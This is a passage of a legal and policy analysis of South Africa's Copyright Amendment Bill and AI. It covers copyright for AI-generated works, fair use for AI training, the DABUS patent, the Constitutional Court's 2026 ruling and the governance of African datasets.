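The British rule, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, has almost the same wording as South Africa's paragraph (h). Ministers introduced it when computer-generated works were expensive to produce, to give investors confidence in AI. The government now doubts that reason, because models produce such works cheaply and in large quantities. It also sees a contradiction in the rule, because computer-generated works must be original to qualify, but British courts now understand originality as an author's own intellectual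 creation.

Even after abolition, British law would protect AI-generated sound recordings and films, because their copyright rewards the producer's investment and does not require human creativity. The South African proposal is broader, since paragraph (a) applies to every kind of work.

### A comic made from prompts

Suppose an artist in Cape Town prompts an image generator several hundred times, keeps sixty pictures, arranges them as a comic, redraws some of the faces and writes the dialogue.

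| Part of the comic | Proposed section 2A(3) | US practice | UK law at present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each picture as generated | No copyright | No copyright | Possibly, under section 9(3) |
| Choice and order of the pictures | No copyright | Copyright, if creative enough | Copyright, if it expresses her creative choices |
| Faces she redrew | Copyright in her changes | Copyright in her changes | Copyright in her changes |
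| Dialogue | Copyright | Copyright | Copyright |

In the United States, anyone could print one of the untouched pictures on a T-shirt, but the comic's creator could sue a publisher who reprinted them all in her order. Under section 2A(3), a rival could take every untouched picture in the same order, add new dialogue and sell the result. In February 2023, the US Copyright Office registered the text and arrangement of a real comic of this kind, *Zarya of the Dawn*, but refused the individual pictures, which came from the image generator Midjourney.

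The American result seems fairer. An editor who chooses and orders sixty old poems can have copyright in the anthology without owning any of the poems. The artist does the same kind of work, and protecting that work gives her no monopoly over what the machine produced. Paragraph (c) is easier to apply, because a court does not have to decide how creative an arrangement is, but it denies her protection for work she did herself.

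### The case for protection

By contrast, Sarumi, Tsebee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing creativity and innovation through the protection of AI-generated works*, call on African countries to protect and support such works so that their creative and digital economies can grow. They overstate the case when they say South Africa has begun to recognise AI as an author, since paragraph (h) makes a person the author. Khan and Gotora (2023), in *One (innovation) flew over the law's head*, doubt that South African law is ready for non-human authors.

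Protection would matter most to small businesses that use AI. Werksmans points out that if a work has no author, nobody has a legal basis for stopping others from using it. A small animation studio in Lagos might use AI to make a series it could not otherwise afford, and a larger foreign company could then copy the footage. The argument that developers don't need copyright doesn't apply to this studio, which is a customer and has to recover its costs.

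Courts in China have protected some AI-generated pictures. In *Li Yunkai v. Liu Yuanchun*, the court held that the claimant had used prompts to determine details of a picture, and that the defendant had infringed his copyright by sharing it online. Supporters of protection can argue that some prompters make creative choices, which a fixed rule like paragraph (c) would ignore.

Decades of protection in Britain have produced minimal evidence that a special right for works with no human author brings any benefit, which counts against having one. However, about a third of respondents answered a question about how abolition would affect their own organisation, and 41% of those expected a negative effect. Some respondents suggested a shorter right of between two and ten years, which would give the studio in Lagos time to sell its series. But the American approach would already protect whatever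 the studio's staff had written, edited or creatively arranged, without rewarding anyone for a model's output alone. Paragraph (c) is therefore harder to defend than the basic requirement of a human author.

### Algorithms and audits for bias

The separate proposal to add algorithms to the exclusions listed in section 2A(1) of the Bill concerns the methods behind a model. Rens and colleagues argue that several developers should be free to implement the same algorithm in their own ways. They cite the European Union's software directive, which excludes algorithms to the extent that they consist of ideas and principles.

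The amendment would stop a company from using copyright in an algorithm to resist an audit for bias. But the company would not have to give auditors access, and it could still keep its system secret. In his own 2025 paper, Rens notes that AI providers have begun to use trade secret protection to conceal training sets and records of interactions. A duty to disclose information to auditors would do more against bias than the amendment.

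The amendment would also keep copyright for computer programs, which the Act defines as stored instructions that direct a computer to bring about a result. A company could argue that its trained model is such a program. The authors would reply that no human wrote it, so section 2A(3) would probably matter more to that dispute than the exclusion of algorithms.

### The DABUS patent

In July 2021 South Africa became the first country to grant a patent that names an AI system as inventor, according to Managing IP's *DABUS*. The system, DABUS, is another of Thaler's, and the patent covers a food container. American, British and European patent offices had refused the same application. South Africa's office checks only the paperwork, not the substance of the invention, so the grant is weak evidence that South African law accepts machine inventors.

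Thaldar and Naidoo (2021), in *AI inventorship*, nevertheless defend it. They argue that courts should read the Patents Act in light of its purpose of promoting innovation, and that Thaler owns what DABUS produces just as the owner of a thing owns its fruits. They relied partly on an Australian judgment that a higher court later overturned. Mhangwane and Cochrane (2022), in *South Africa was wrong to patent an AI's 'invention'*, disagree. Mupangavanhu (2025), in *Generative AI and South Africa's intellectual property law*, infers from the Act's use of "he" and "she" that only people can be inventors at present, but wants lawmakers to reconsider the rules. Hlomani appears to have written nothing about DABUS, and his view of AI inventors cannot be inferred from his arguments about copyright.

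## What became of the proposals and what other Africans propose

Parliament adopted none of the 2023 recommendations. The Bill it passed in February 2024 does not mention AI and is still not law. In June 2026 the Constitutional Court upheld fair use, on which the 2023 submission's case for AI training depends, but struck down part of the Bill. Other African work has meanwhile addressed questions the submission left out, such as who controls a dataset and who shares in the money it earns.

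### The Western Cape committee

Research ICT Africa sent its comments to the National Council of Provinces in January 2023 and to the Western Cape in February, according to its *Submission on the Copyright Amendment Bill to the Western Cape Legislature* (2023). The Western Cape Provincial Parliament's *Committee Report* (2023) records that on 11 May the provincial committee authorised the province's delegates not to support the Bill and called for a complete redraft.

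The committee complained that nobody had studied the Bill's effects on particular industries, that the drafting was poor and that the public had too little say. It also objected to fair use, which it thought would deprive copyright owners of property arbitrarily and breach international treaties. It cited an assessment by the accountancy firm PwC that publishing could lose 1,250 jobs, and a warning that American trade measures could cost South Africa about R12 billion in exports. Members from the African National Congress and Al Jama-ah disagreed and supported the Bill.

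The committee did not mention AI in its reasons, although both Rens and colleagues and the copyright consultant Denise Nicholson had raised it. Nicholson had written that fair use would advance AI and robotics. Her comments appear in the *Copyright Amendment Bill and Performers' Protection Amendment Bill Matrix* (2023), a table in which the national Department of Trade, Industry and Competition (the dtic) answered submissions to the committee. The department's only reply to her points on fair use and AI was that it had noted them.

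The committee's silence is weak evidence of what it thought about AI, because most of the committee opposed the whole of section 12A, to which Rens and colleagues had proposed adding three words.

When the Western Cape's provincial government argued that a commercial use can never be fair, the department replied that the Bill's exceptions "are for non-commercial purposes". That is narrower than section 12A, under which a court weighs commercial purpose along with other factors. This reply could have worried Rens and colleagues more, because it would shut out the start-ups they wanted to help.

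### The text that Parliament passed

Parliament gives each version of a bill a letter. The provinces were considering version D, and lawmakers were still changing its details. In the National Council of Provinces' *Select Committee Amendments to Copyright Amendment Bill [B 13D—2017]*, for example, the Council's committee rewrote part of the definition of the organisations that serve readers with disabilities. By 31 August 2023 version F was before the provinces for their final vote, according to the Economic Development Portfolio Committee's *Committee Report on the Final Mandate on the Copyright Amendment Bill* (2023). The Parliament of South Africa reports that the National Assembly passed it on 29 February 2024 and sent it to the President the same day.

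| 2023 recommendation | In version F? | What follows if version F becomes law |
|---|---|---|
| Add "including informational analysis" after "research" in section 12A | No | Developers must argue that training is research, or resembles another listed purpose |
| Add section 2A(3), which limits copyright to human creativity | No | Courts must decide whether AI outputs qualify |
| Put "natural" before "person" in the definition of author | No | A company can still be the author of some works |
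| Add algorithms to the exclusions in section 2A(1) | No | The exclusion of mathematical concepts probably covers them |

The omission on AI outputs matters more than the others. On training and algorithms, Rens and colleagues had asked only for clearer wording of rules they thought the Bill already contained, but they had no such rules to rely on for outputs. The 1978 Act still treats the person who arranged for a computer-generated work to be made as its author, and version F would not stop a court from applying that rule to a picture made from a prompt.

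### The Constitutional Court's ruling

President Cyril Ramaphosa had returned an earlier version of the Bill to Parliament in June 2020. Among other things, he objected that Parliament had not asked for public comment on changes to the fair use clause. Parliament fixed the procedural problems, but he still doubted that the new exceptions were constitutional. On 10 October 2024 he asked the Constitutional Court to decide (*Ex parte President of the Republic of South Africa*, 2026). The Court heard the case in May 2025 and ruled on 26 June 2026.

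The Constitutional Court upheld section 12A, on fair use. The majority held that fair use takes something from copyright owners, but that the loss is limited and justified and the standard is not too vague, according to the Court's *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2026). The law firm Spoor & Fisher (2026) reports that the Court also reasoned that several countries have adopted fair use without anyone successfully challenging it under international law, and that a shortage of precedent is no special objection to fair use, because South African courts have also decided few cases on fair dealing.

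The Court also upheld the exceptions for temporary copies, for libraries and for making computer programs work together. It struck down sections 12D(1) to (5), which would have let educational institutions copy works for teaching and, in some circumstances, reproduce whole textbooks. The majority held that these subsections went further than the right to education required and shifted the state's duty to pay for textbooks onto authors and publishers. Justice Steven Majiedt, alone among nine judges, would have upheld them. He argued that the Court had no evidence of how they would work in practice and should wait for a real dispute before weighing education against copyright.

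The Court left the royalty provisions undecided. Sections 6A, 7A and 8A would require a company that has acquired or licensed a work to pay the author a share of what it earns from the work. Thomas (2026) explains in *A decade in the making* that the President's original complaint concerned a few subsections, which Parliament then dealt with. The President raised a broader argument about retrospective effect only in Court, although the law required him to put it to Parliament first.

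These provisions might entitle authors to part of the fee when their publishers sell access to their books for AI training. They would not help an author whose work a developer copied under fair use, since there would be no fee to share.

The Court objected that Parliament had not made clear in section 12D which institutions could benefit or what counted as a commercial purpose. A separate exception for AI that simply allowed "informational analysis", without defining it or limiting its effect on the market, would be open to similar objections. Rens and colleagues put the term inside section 12A, where the fairness factors would still apply, and that choice looks better after the ruling than it did in 2023.

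### "Such as" and AI training

Section 12A permits fair use "for purposes such as the following", and research is the first purpose listed. In 2023 the Western Cape government objected that "such as" left the list open. Adams & Adams' *Constitutional Court Delivers Landmark but Incomplete Copyright Ruling* (2026) reports that the Court has now read those words narrowly. Under that reading, they do not cover every use of a copyright work, and a court must always consider whether the use substitutes for the original. The firm, which represented an outside party that made arguments in the case, concludes that developers can no longer rely on the Bill's exceptions to train AI.

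The firm's conclusion applies only to training that involves mass copying for a commercial system whose outputs compete with the works it was trained on. That describes a model that imitates one artist's pictures, but not a university's isiZulu translation model. Because research is on the list, the university does not need to rely on the words "such as", but it would still have to show that its copying was fair.

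A start-up that trains a customer-service chatbot is in a weaker position. If a court did not accept its work as research, the start-up would have to show that its purpose resembles the listed ones. Under a narrow reading, it could fail that test even if it had not harmed any author's sales.

Supporters of the Bill read the judgment more hopefully. *Constitutional Court Judgement on the Copyright Amendment Bill in South Africa* (2026) reports that the Court preferred fair use to a closed list because fair use can adapt, and that the judges warned that excessive copyright protection can stifle innovation. A developer would quote those passages. But developers usually copy whole works, and the summary also reports that the Court described transformative use as taking a limited part of one work to make a new one, as in a parody.

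Myburgh also points out that the Court did not discuss whether a use has a different purpose from the original work, although section 12A lists that factor and it is probably the one that helps AI developers most. He finds the Court's analysis unconvincing, but thinks its narrow reading will bind later courts. It is uncertain how far that reading would bind them in a case about AI, because the judges did not consider generative AI and upheld section 12A only "within the scope of the President's referral". Copyright owners can also challenge the section again once it is in force and they can show actual harm.

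The wording that Rens and colleagues proposed would therefore matter more now than when they wrote it. In 2023, a developer whose work was not research could hope that an open list would cover it. If the list is only partly open, the chatbot company could cite an express mention of informational analysis to support its case, although the word "including" would still tie that analysis to research.

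The added words would still settle little in advance because, as Thomas notes, South African judges have almost no domestic precedent on fair use and will have to build the law case by case.

### After the ruling

As of early December 2026, the Bill is still not law. The President cannot sign it while it contains unconstitutional provisions, so it has to return to Parliament. SAMRO (2026), the music rights organisation, stressed that the judgment did not change the current rules for creators and users. Anyone who trains a model in South Africa is still subject to the 1978 Act and fair dealing.

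Commentators disagree about how much Parliament may now change. Acts Online's *Constitutional Court Rules on Copyright and Performers’ Protection Amendment Bills* (2026) says that the parliamentary committee will confine its review and public consultation to the education provisions and the matching parts of a companion bill on performers' rights. That would prevent Parliament from adding provisions on AI. Adams & Adams want Parliament to reconsider the entire framework, with AI in mind and a proper study of its economic effects. Myburgh thinks lawmakers could also reject or withdraw the Bill, as happened to the only other national bill that the Court found unconstitutional by this route.

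Further delay also harms people who have no interest in AI. In October, Broughton (2026) reported in *Blind SA Takes Minister to Court Over Access to World Libraries* that Blind SA, an organisation of blind and visually impaired people, was suing the trade minister, Parks Tau. It wants South Africa to join a treaty that would open foreign digital libraries to its members, but Tau says the Bill must come into force first. Blind SA's chief executive, Votelwa Majola, said the Court had not said what should happen next and that the decision was now the minister's. She wanted him to bring the Bill back with only the five invalid subsections removed.

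If Parliament takes that course, section 12A could become law fairly soon without any mention of AI. The 2023 proposals would then need a new amendment bill, and the first one has already taken more than nine years.

### Who controls African data

Even if Parliament had accepted every recommendation, African researchers would still have lacked some of the material they need, a problem Okorie addresses in work on public broadcasters. These broadcasters hold large archives in African languages, partly because laws such as South Africa's Broadcasting Act of 1999 and Nigeria's television authority law of 2004 require them to broadcast in those languages. Section 12A would remove only the copyright obstacle to using the recordings, and a researcher may also have to deal with privacy, data protection, competition and contract law.

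The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence is a standard set of terms for African datasets, written from the perspective of the people who supply the data. It gives users in Africa and other developing countries easier conditions than users in wealthy countries, who are expected to share benefits in return. Rens and colleagues, by contrast, proposed one exception for everyone. By treating these groups differently, the licence partly answers the objection that foreign technology companies would gain most from fair use.

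But the exception could weaken the licence, because a copyright licence has force only where the user would otherwise infringe. If training on a collection of isiZulu recordings is fair use, a foreign company that trains its model in South Africa needs no licence and can ignore the duty to share benefits. The collection's managers could make every user accept a contract before downloading it, but the Bill also contains a "contract override" clause, which would make terms unenforceable if they restrict what copyright law allows. A court might apply that clause to the benefit-sharing terms.

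Supporters of both ideas could reduce the conflict by treating such terms as relevant to fairness. A company that took a community's recordings and refused to honour the terms would then have a weaker claim to fair use than a university that followed them. Section 12A allows a judge to do this, since courts must consider all relevant factors, but does not require it.

Sharing benefits with a community also raises the question of who belongs to it. The Bill would give Indigenous communities part of the royalty when somebody resells visual art that includes their cultural expressions or knowledge. In his 2023 comments to the Western Cape committee, Sadulla Karjiker, a professor of intellectual property law, asked who would decide which community should benefit, and warned that the cost of finding out could consume the money. His objection is stronger for a training set, which may contain stories,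 songs and speech from many communities. The Bill's provision would not help these communities in any case, because it applies to resales, and training a model on an artwork does not involve reselling it.

The 2026 reports from Strathmore University's intellectual property centre in Nairobi cover Indigenous knowledge as well as AI strategies and ownership. The 2023 submission does not discuss Indigenous knowledge, and its approach to ownership suits the subject poorly because section 2A(3) would require proof of human authorship. A community that has passed a design or remedy down over generations often cannot name the authors. Copyright already serves such communities poorly, and South Africa has a separate Indigenous knowledge law from 2019, which Nicholson considered more practical than provisions in the Copyright Act.

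The trade secrecy that Rens describes in his own 2025 paper is another obstacle, because communities cannot claim a share of a model's benefits, or object to its use of their material, if they cannot find out what is in its training set.

National copyright laws are also a poor fit for languages spoken in more than one country. Setswana is spoken in Botswana and South Africa, so a researcher who gathers texts from both countries must comply with two copyright laws. The 2023 briefs recommended that African countries amend their laws, but if each country worded its amendments differently, the researcher would still have to satisfy the stricter of the two laws. Common rules would solve that problem, though South Africa's experience since 2017 suggests that even one parliament can take a long time to agree on amendments.
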